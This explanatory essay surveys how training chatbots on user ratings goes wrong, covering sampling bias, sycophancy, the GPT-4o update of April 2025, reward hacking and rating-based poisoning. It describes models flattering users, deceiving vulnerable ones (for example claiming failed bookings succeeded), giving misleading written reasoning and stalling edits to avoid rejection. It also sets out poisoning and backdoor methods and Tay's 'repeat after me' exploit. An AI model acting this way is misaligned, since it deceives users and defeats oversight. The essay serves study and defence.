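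The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if its estimates of who liked what are already correct. The records show only how often people copy each kind of response, and a copying rate of 8% could mean that 80% of people like it and a tenth of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 80% of those copy it. Distinguishing these cases requires something else, such as an assumption about which kinds of response people tend to copy. The method can distinguish them in experiments where researchers simulate the silence, but these experiments do not show how well it would work with real users.

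Another approach is to compare the people who give feedback with one another and correct for those who lean unusually far in some direction. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves that if annotators have different biases, no single reward can reproduce them all. But a bias that all of them share looks exactly like a real preference, and the model can learn it as one. If only people who enjoy flattery leave ratings, for example, comparing them with one another won't reveal that bias.

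The most promising corrections therefore bring in better information from outside the sample. Xia and colleagues did this for AI judges, which can label any number of comparisons cheaply but have biases of their own, such as favouring longer answers. Their method has the AI judge relabel a small set of comparisons that people have already labelled. It measures how much the AI's labels distort training on that set, then subtracts the distortion from training on the large AI-labelled set. In tests on summaries and short dialogues, the results were close to those of a model trained only on human labels. The method treats the small human-labelled set as the truth, so it would pass on any skew in that set. Still, a few hundred or a few thousand labels from carefully chosen people might correct a much larger collection in this way. Meng reached a similar conclusion about surveys, that small, high-quality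 samples deserve far more weight than their size suggests when researchers combine sources.

### How much the choice of people mattered in PRISM

This matters only if people want different things from a chatbot. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected the data mentioned earlier to find out whether they do. They recruited the 1,500 participants, all English speakers, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two subsamples roughly matched the adult populations of the United Kingdom and the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, but the full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

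Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models, nine open and twelve commercial, included GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Cohere's Command, Llama 7B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B. Their makers have long since replaced them, so PRISM can't show which chatbot people would prefer today, but it is still useful for showing how which models people preferred depended on who was asked.

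The models' ranking varied with the participants' region and the subject of conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in conversations on any topic participants chose, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance. Scores from 100 participants drawn at random barely separated the ten best models, and the regional groups were also fairly small.

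Participants also brought up different subjects. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. A skewed sample can therefore leave a model with little training on the questions that underrepresented people would have asked. But even when people asked the same thing, their opinions differed. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants, for instance, asked about the existence of God in nearly the same words but preferred different answers.

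In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. They compared seven ways of choosing the group:

- 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from the representative sample
- 100 men
- 100 white people
- 100 people aged 45 or over

Each group picked the model it had rated highest on average. The researchers then checked how the whole population and the people left out of each group had rated that model, and repeated this with many random draws. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the American data, groups of men also made worse choices for the population than mixed groups of the same size.

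The groups of white people chose models that the American population rated higher on average than those chosen by 100 representative people, but their choices left non-white people worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the narrower sample was better. To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of a population is white. White people give model A an average of 70 points and everyone else gives it 60, while both groups give model B 66. Model A leads by one point overall, but by four points among white people. A group of 100 white people will usually notice the larger lead and choose A, while a mixed group will more often miss the small lead by chance and choose B. The white group therefore picks the model with the higher average more reliably, but each time it does, everyone else gets a model they rate six points lower.

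Participants in the American sample rated even the most popular model highest only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. Chance would give 25%, so it was a clear favourite, but it would have done no better than 45% against all twenty rivals at once. Many of those who chose another answer may have preferred it only slightly, so they were not necessarily badly served. Still, the result means that better sampling alone cannot produce a model that is everyone's first choice.

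The experiment tested choosing between finished models, not training one. GitHub makes a similar choice when it uses the reactions of a small share of users to decide which candidate model to release. Training on the feedback of 100 white people might have larger or smaller effects.

Later projects have gathered larger samples. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports how 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States compared 28 newer models. The researchers recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political allegiance as well as country. The dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) includes samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each of several countries.

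### Whose opinions reward models favour

If skewed samples shape what reward models learn, some groups' opinions should earn higher scores than others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) examined seven openly available reward models, partly with 493 questions from American opinion surveys on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. Yang had each model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey. The closer these percentages were to a group's real answers, the better the model matched that group.

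How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On the PRISM data, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the groups that were matched best were largely the same across models. When 60 American groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the correlation between the models' rankings averaged 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the South with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked highly. The match was worst for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The rankings were most similar across models for income (0.91) and much less similar for ethnicity (0.30).

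These results show that the reward models share a leaning, but not what causes it. A reward model starts out as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, and it may reflect opinions in that text. At least one of the seven, UltraRM, was also trained partly on AI-generated ratings. The measure may also favour some groups. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, its percentages will be nearly equal, and it will appear closest to whichever group is most divided. This could help explain why groups with firm shared views scored poorly. To establish how much the feedback sample contributes, researchers would need to train otherwise identical reward models on feedback from different people.

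Yang also tried to correct the leaning by prompting the reward model to favour a particular group's views, but there was no evidence that this worked.

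## What happens when users' approval becomes the target?

If every user rated every answer honestly, the feedback would have no selection bias, but the ratings could still teach a chatbot to serve people badly. A rating records how an answer struck someone as they read it. A tenant may be pleased when a chatbot praises their angry letter to the landlord, then send it and lose the chance of a deal. Even when nobody intends harm, training on ratings can strengthen sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

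### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, which score, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy once they were combined. The company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal,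 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make training favour flattery even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, the candid answer leads by 0.7 points, but if the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

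OpenAI's account does not establish how much the thumbs data contributed. The company said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. Later research supports the concern about memory. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. No training was involved, so a chatbot can become more sycophantic towards someone just from having information about them.

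Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of behaviour, and the results mostly looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', and people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy among those it used to decide on a release. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups is likely to do well on them whether or not it serves people well.

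By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates.

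### What Meta's users liked and what it cost

Meta's experiment with heart reactions gives clearer evidence of cause, because the versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. The model was also fairly large, at 70 billion parameters. Han and colleagues found that the versions that earned more hearts did worse on other measures. Scores from the helpfulness reward model, which was trained on hired annotators' judgements, fell by 4% with the lighter weight on hearts and 16% with the heavier one, and safety scores also fell.

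Lower scores from annotators do not prove that users were worse off, since the annotators may have been wrong about what users need. But some of the heart model's scoring is hard to defend. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them, and removing such examples from the training data barely helped. It was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone may be much of what people want but flattery may also be hardest to notice.

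Programmers rarely leave hearts, but training on their behaviour creates similar problems. Cursor says reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better, is "especially acute" when a model is trained on live use. Besides issuing the broken commands described earlier, Cursor's coding model learned to put off making edits by asking needless questions, according to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers. Delaying the edits kept users from rejecting them.

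### An experiment with gameable users

Theorists had long predicted that a system trained on people's approval would learn to influence those people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers labelled the highest-rated conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated thumbs-down, then trained the model on them with KTO. They repeated this with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings stopped improving.

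They chose four settings in which they expected ratings to reward harmful behaviour:

- Therapy talk: the user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and likes being encouraged.
- Booking: the chatbot's booking tool fails where the user can't see it, and the user dislikes hearing about the error.
- Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they do, they enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
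- Politics: the user likes a chatbot that shares their opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, and the booking chatbot told users that failed bookings had succeeded. In the advice setting, the model left out the dangers and greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. In the political setting, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

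At first every simulated user rewarded such replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, because many real people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement in a habit they know is bad for them. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into gameable users, who could be led to give positive feedback by harmful means such as deception, and non-gameable users. Background information suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

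The other 98% did not protect this minority, because the model could treat the groups differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that gameable users approve of 90% of encouraging replies and 20% of sensible ones, and that everyone else does the reverse. Giving everybody sensible advice earns approval 88.6% of the time, and giving everybody encouragement earns it 21.4% of the time. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each the replies it prefers gets 90%. The extra 1.4 points come entirely from misleading 2% of the users, and training that rewards approval pushes the model to mislead them. The result also held when the background information did not say who was gullible.

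### Why tests and filters missed the harm

If 2% of users are gameable and a model misleads all of them and nobody else, its overall rate of harmful replies is 2%. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations then has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful replies. Public tests can miss the problem completely if they include no gameable users. Williams and colleagues ran their models on two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Training often had no effect on the scores even when all users were gameable, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original model.

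The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harm. The first, mixing in examples of people preferring safe answers, did not help much, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the scores on the public tests, so a developer could have concluded that the model had become safer when it was still misleading vulnerable users.

Their other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions, including one with a list of principles and another with a five-point scale of harm. The filters often reduced the harm, but none worked well in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, they flagged most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce such replies from the borderline cases they missed. In the booking setting, a filter stopped the model from claiming that failed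 bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter caught this less reliably, and a real user might never realise that the tool had failed.

The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked a therapy model to reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not show how a model arrives at its answer, so a reviewer who took it at face value could mistake manipulation for concern for the user.

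Williams and colleagues used simulated users and settings designed to reward bad behaviour, so their result may not carry over to real users. They concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic, especially in the advice setting, but argue that the result requires only a small minority of real users to give such ratings. They add that repeatedly releasing a manipulative model to real people would be costly and raise ethical problems. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. Those people were hired to judge answers, and a model usually knows nothing about such annotators, so it can learn only the tricks that work on most of them. Users reveal a great deal about themselves, so a model can more easily adapt to their individual weaknesses.

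The small size of the experiment's model is a weaker objection, since harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Far more capable models now exist, and they may be better both at finding users whose ratings can be gamed and at recognising that they should not exploit them. The experiment shows that ratings can reward targeting these users, but not how often a company's full training process, with its other reward signals, would produce this behaviour.

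### Bad advice that people prefer

In the simulations, the researchers decided what users would like, whereas Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked real people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 leading models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, the models approved about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish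 home, while GPT-4o blamed the park and called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four such conflicts, then read a reply that supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how people who received supportive replies differed from those who received critical ones.

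| | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. A single exchange produced these differences, which were about the same whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, and whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

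Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to consult it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their own view. A developer who trained on these people's ratings would reward the replies that made them less willing to apologise. The ratings differed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale in the real conflicts, but as the landlord example showed, training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour.

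The study had no neutral replies, because participants tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. It therefore can't separate the effects of support from those of criticism, and perhaps people simply dislike being told they are wrong. In either case, a reward model would learn to score the supportive reply higher. The participants were all American, and the study measured their intentions just after the exchange, not whether they later made peace.

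### How much sycophancy comes from feedback?

None of this proves that training on human preferences is the main source of sycophancy. A model may learn to be sycophantic from ordinary text, or from the example answers it imitates before any preference training.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when preference training makes the problem worse. It assumes that the developer knows the whole population's preferences exactly, so there is no sampling error. For a prompt in which the user states something false, it compares answers that agree with the user to answers that correct them. With light training, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. The gap between the two averages equals the logarithm of the vote ratio between an agreeing and a correcting answer, as in the landlord example, averaged over all such pairs.

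Training can therefore make agreement rarer even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, because strong objections to a few terrible answers can outweigh a mild preference for many flattering ones. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth because agreeing would be plainly dangerous. The average log-odds in favor of agreement are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, so training would make agreement slightly rarer.

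The researchers tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that wrongly agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected them. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring answer from a larger set, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

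The researchers also suspect that sycophancy will be worse when users rate answers to their own prompts than when independent annotators do, because users are likely to share any misconceptions in their prompts. They did not test this, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a pattern that fits it. They had an AI grader measure how strongly each answer in three preference datasets validated the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. When users made moral claims that the grader judged invalid, the difference was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, the dataset with balanced national samples, where people slightly preferred the less validating answers. Across all kinds of claims, the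 differences were +8.6 and +1.5 points, respectively.

Better sampling might therefore help, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend trying it. But the two datasets also differ in what people asked about and how the researchers presented the task. A voter in Chatbot Arena may pick the answer they enjoy, while an annotator in a study of values may think harder about which answer is right. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from who answered and how much from what they thought they were judging.

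*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming preferences for sycophancy. It reports three sycophancy tests on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the versions their developers had released from each stage of training. After the stage in which models imitate example answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

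This is good evidence that removing preference training would not remove sycophancy, but weaker evidence that preferences are harmless. More advanced models had written many of the example answers, and preference training may have made those models sycophantic. Yang and colleagues could not check this because the models' makers do not publish their training methods. The researchers also found that, in the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers resembled sycophantic ones more than the rejected answers did. They studied fixed collections of preferences, not repeated training on live users' reactions.

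Some of the disagreement may come from the tests, many of which count how often a model abandons its answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this number depends on both how strongly the objection moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer, and that the later stages of training mostly change the firmness. A model can therefore give way less often because it has become more confident, even if users' opinions influence it as much as before.

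Preference training can also leave existing problems in place. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a penalty for agreeing with false claims, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common than in the starting model. If Yang and colleagues are right, the starting model is already quite sycophantic, and this penalty would leave it that way. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which a model can express by what it leaves out. *Who's in Charge?* found something similar with one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers used it to choose among up to 32 replies to prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over users' judgement. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the selected reply did so.

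### Approval and interest in a perfect sample

In another version of the example about letters to landlords, all 100,000 people rate the chatbot's reply. While reading it, 70,000 prefer flattery. A month later, after the landlords have answered, 80,000 wish the chatbot had been candid. Ratings collected on the first day give flattery a reward advantage of ln(70/30), or 0.85, whereas those collected a month later would give candour an advantage of ln(80/20), or 1.39.

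Correcting for selection bias cannot fix the first set of ratings, because nobody is missing from it. Meng's formula gives zero error when everyone responds, but that is the error in estimating what people approve of at the time. The gap between their approval and their interests is a separate error, and a perfectly representative sample reproduces it in full. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, none of the personal traits tested, including demographics and personality, significantly changed how much more people liked and trusted the supportive replies. Giving more weight to an underrepresented group would therefore probably not have removed the preference.

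A developer could instead try to measure satisfaction over a longer period. In its first statement about the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help only if the long-term measure did not also reward sycophancy. The easiest such measure to collect is whether people come back. Meta chose hearts partly because they predict return visits. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But the people whose chatbot told them they were right also wanted to come back more, so a model trained to bring users back could become more sycophantic.

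Asking people again later would be better, provided that they have learned how things turned out. *Who's in Charge?* used the AI judge described earlier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude for those that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Where the judge found signs that users had actually acted against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret, approval was well below average. Where it found signs that they had adopted false beliefs, approval was still above average, probably because they did not know they had been misled. The ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies, so the data can't show that the distortion caused the approval. They do suggest that a later rating would catch the harms people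 come to recognise but miss those they never discover.

Even fully informed users can rate only what the chatbot did for them. The other person in a quarrel and the landlords who receive the letters still can't rate the chatbot.

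## Can ordinary users deliberately teach a system bad behaviour?

Some users try to make a chatbot behave badly, for fun or for gain. In one experiment, a hundred dishonest ratings were enough to change how a small model answered questions on one subject, but nobody ran that test on a company's full training process. The most famous case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests.

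### What Tay repeated and what it learned

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and designed it to talk like a 19-year-old American woman. The company said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within 16 hours, Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist, and Microsoft had taken it offline. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) is more careful than its headline, which gives the usual version of the story.

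The Verge looked through Tay's tweets and found that many of the worst were copies. A user could write "repeat after me", and Tay would post whatever came next. Copying on command requires no learning, and it doesn't show how Tay would have answered the next user. An outside analyst argued in the blog post *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) that the command was a stock feature of older chatbot software, but it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built it in.

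Other offensive tweets were not copies. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody had dictated this, but it may have come from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay rather than from users that day. Within 15 hours Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and wrote "i love feminism now", which looks more like echoing different people than adopting a view. Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned. To find out, someone would have to check whether Tay's replies to friendly users got worse over the day.

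Microsoft's own statements give mixed evidence on whether users taught Tay to behave badly. In one, the company described inappropriate replies that Tay gave "as it learns". In another, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which sounds more like misuse of a feature.

How much sabotage a chatbot attracts also depends on where it runs. About 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot with a reputation for kindness. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites a journalist's explanation that XiaoIce operated in a very different environment.

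### Planting a false claim with ratings

A user who gets a chatbot to post something offensive has embarrassed the company, but has not necessarily changed what other people will see. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user who can only write prompts and rate responses could make such a change. The attacker gets the model to produce varied answers and rates the false one highly. After the developer trains on these ratings, the model may give the false answer to people who ask ordinary questions about the subject.

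The researchers mixed dishonest ratings with ordinary ones from a public dataset and used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They tried to plant three things: belief in an invented animal, false financial news, and a habit of writing code with a known security flaw. The table shows the results when 200 of 2,000 ratings were dishonest. Each multiple-choice question had two options, one of which was the attacker's.

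| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65%, in two versions of the attack | Original answers returned |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Original answers returned |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

In another run, the researchers used only 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 honest ones. One person could leave 100 ratings in an afternoon. The model still chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with a baseline of 34%. Scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who ran only that test would not have noticed the attack.

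The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. A multiple-choice question states the false claim, which real users seldom do. When the researchers asked open questions about invented facts, training on up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them dishonest, did not change the model's answers. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were dishonest, the model repeated the false claim only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, and Hillel and colleagues suggest this was because the model could already write the code both ways and training only had to shift it towards one of them, whereas the invented animal contradicted what it had learned.

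The training method also affected how often the model repeated the false claim about the animal. With DPO, it chose the claim in 11% of multiple-choice questions and made it in 5% of open-ended answers. The researchers call this comparable to the result with KTO, but with KTO the model had chosen the claim in 51% to 65% of the multiple-choice questions.

The researchers trained only models that are small by current standards. GPT-5, a far more capable model, produced the attacker's answer in 43% of their trials, but this is only the first step of the attack, and they did not train GPT-5 on the ratings. They also could not test the filters and additional reward signals that companies use. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden sabotage of AI systems, argues that an outsider could gradually shift a model through thumbs-up ratings, among other methods, but does not demonstrate it. An attacker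 who can write training records directly has a much easier task. With that access, the falsehood appeared in 97% of the same small model's multiple-choice answers and 93% of its open-ended ones.

### Why a hundred ratings can outweigh ten thousand

In the experiment with financial news, the number of dishonest ratings mattered more than their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the dishonest ratings all push the model in one direction, while the honest ones are mostly about other things and don't counteract them. In the landlord example, people who preferred flattery had to outvote people who preferred candour. An attacker can avoid having to outvote anyone by choosing a subject that nobody else is rating. An attacker who supplies 100 of 10,100 ratings has supplied about 1% of the total but possibly all the ratings on that subject.

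If this explanation is right, false claims about popular subjects should be harder to plant. If 900 honest users also rated answers about the same piece of financial news and rejected the false version, the attacker would have only a tenth of the ratings on that subject. A little-known person, company or piece of software would not have this protection. Ratings can also be scarce on subjects that matter to many people. Landlords who left 100 ratings would outnumber the 60 tenants whose ratings reached the training data in the earlier example.

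Some products let users supply text as well as ratings. When a programmer corrects a coding assistant's suggestion, the correction goes to the assistant's developer, and an attacker can write anything in it. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of attack on two coding systems rebuilt for research. One showed the model earlier users' corrections as examples, and the other kept training its model on users' feedback. Malicious feedback made both systems suggest harmful code. In the second, it created backdoors, which are learned behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. The existing defences that the researchers investigated were ineffective. They did not attack a commercial service, though GitHub also collects suggestions that users have changed.

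### Judging users as well as ratings

Developers can try to remove dishonest feedback before training. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) created a benchmark at Meta called SafetyMix to compare ways of doing this. They trained a small model to sort messages into safe and unsafe, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users, about ten per user. When all the users were honest, the model got 4% of new messages wrong. When half of them were hostile and gave the wrong label 80% of the time, the error rose to 31%.

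To filter the data, the researchers trained a model on part of it, had the model predict the labels for the rest, and treated a label as suspicious if the prediction disagreed. One filter removed each suspicious example, and another removed everything from users who had too many. A combined filter removed everything from the worst users and then the suspicious examples from those who remained, which cut the error to 12%.

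Looking at all of a user's labels together helps because several disagreements with the checking model are much stronger evidence of hostility than one. Suppose the checking model is right 80% of the time. Its labels will differ from an honest user's on 20% of messages, and from those of a hostile user who gives the wrong label 80% of the time on 68%. A hostile user is therefore 3.4 times as likely as an honest one to differ from the model on a single message, and about 340 times as likely to differ on seven out of ten.

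The next table shows the error rates for two kinds of hostile user. The second kind submitted only unsafe messages, worded to be hard for a model to recognise as unsafe, and marked them all as safe.

| Filter | Users who gave mostly wrong labels | Users who marked only unsafe text as safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
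| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of hostile data | 8% | 5% |

All three practical filters made matters worse for the second kind. The checking model learns from the same data it is supposed to check. In this test, the honest users had labelled only straightforward messages, so every subtly unsafe message in the data was labelled "safe". A model trained on those labels tends to reproduce them. It may then flag correct labels as wrong instead, and 71% of the examples the first filter removed were not hostile.

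This cannot be the whole explanation, because the filter that removed suspicious users produced the highest error even though it removed 63% of the hostile data and nothing else. Ju and colleagues suggest that the lopsided labels contributed, and leave the problem to future research. A gentler method, which kept every label but blended it with the model's own prediction, did no harm in this case, but it reduced the error caused by ordinary hostile users only to 24%.

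The attacker with the invented animal would have the same advantage. As with a bias that all annotators share, comparing the ratings with one another would not reveal the problem, so the developer needs some labels on the subject from people it has reason to trust.

### What BlenderBot's users did

Meta also studied real users by opening a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that the company retrained the model in large batches rather than during conversations. This gave its researchers time to examine the data before training on it. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) found that about 30% of the people who talked to the chatbot tried to provoke it or sent toxic messages.

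Much of these people's feedback nevertheless seemed genuine. When hired judges reviewed hostile conversations, they considered 81% of the chatbot messages that users had liked to be good, compared with 77% of unrated messages and 36% of those marked off topic. The pattern was similar in ordinary conversations. People who insult a chatbot may still rate its answers honestly, so a developer who discarded all their feedback would lose useful data, especially their complaints.

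Filtering by user helped only a little. A reward model trained on about 94,000 user reactions predicted hired judges' verdicts correctly 80.7% of the time, and removing users who disagreed with the model too often raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 labels from other hired judges reached 88.8%, or 89.2% with the filtered user feedback added. The test favoured the judges' labels because it measured agreement with hired judges. Meta's researchers still improved the chatbot with the collected conversations. Judges rated 94.4% of the new version's responses good, compared with 85.3% for the old one, although the new version's training also relied on judges' labels and safety data.

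### Giving each user a reliability score

Later methods estimate how far to trust each user. A company can test hired annotators with questions whose answers it knows, or ask them the same thing twice, but ordinary users choose their own questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way round this for products that sometimes show two responses side by side. The company generates one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, then watches how often each user picks the stronger model's response. They assume that

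P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the share of such choices that attentive people would make, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, an attentive user will pick the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons and a careless one in about 25. The company can estimate η from these counts and drop the users with the lowest scores.

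Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, and removed the lowest-scoring fifth. In one test, a model trained on the remaining choices beat the starting model 67% of the time, compared with 63% without the filter. In another, the filter raised the figure from 58% to 64%. The filter didn't help when both responses came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then had the same pattern of choices.

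The simulated users were careless rather than hostile, and a patient saboteur could pass this test. Suppose someone answers 45 of the 50 comparisons honestly and uses the other five to promote a false claim. If both models make the claim about equally often, this person will pick the stronger model about 36 times, almost the same as an honest user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of this kind of training, criticises such scores for summarising each person with one number that is the same in every context. A saboteur can exploit this by being reliable on every topic except the one they are targeting.

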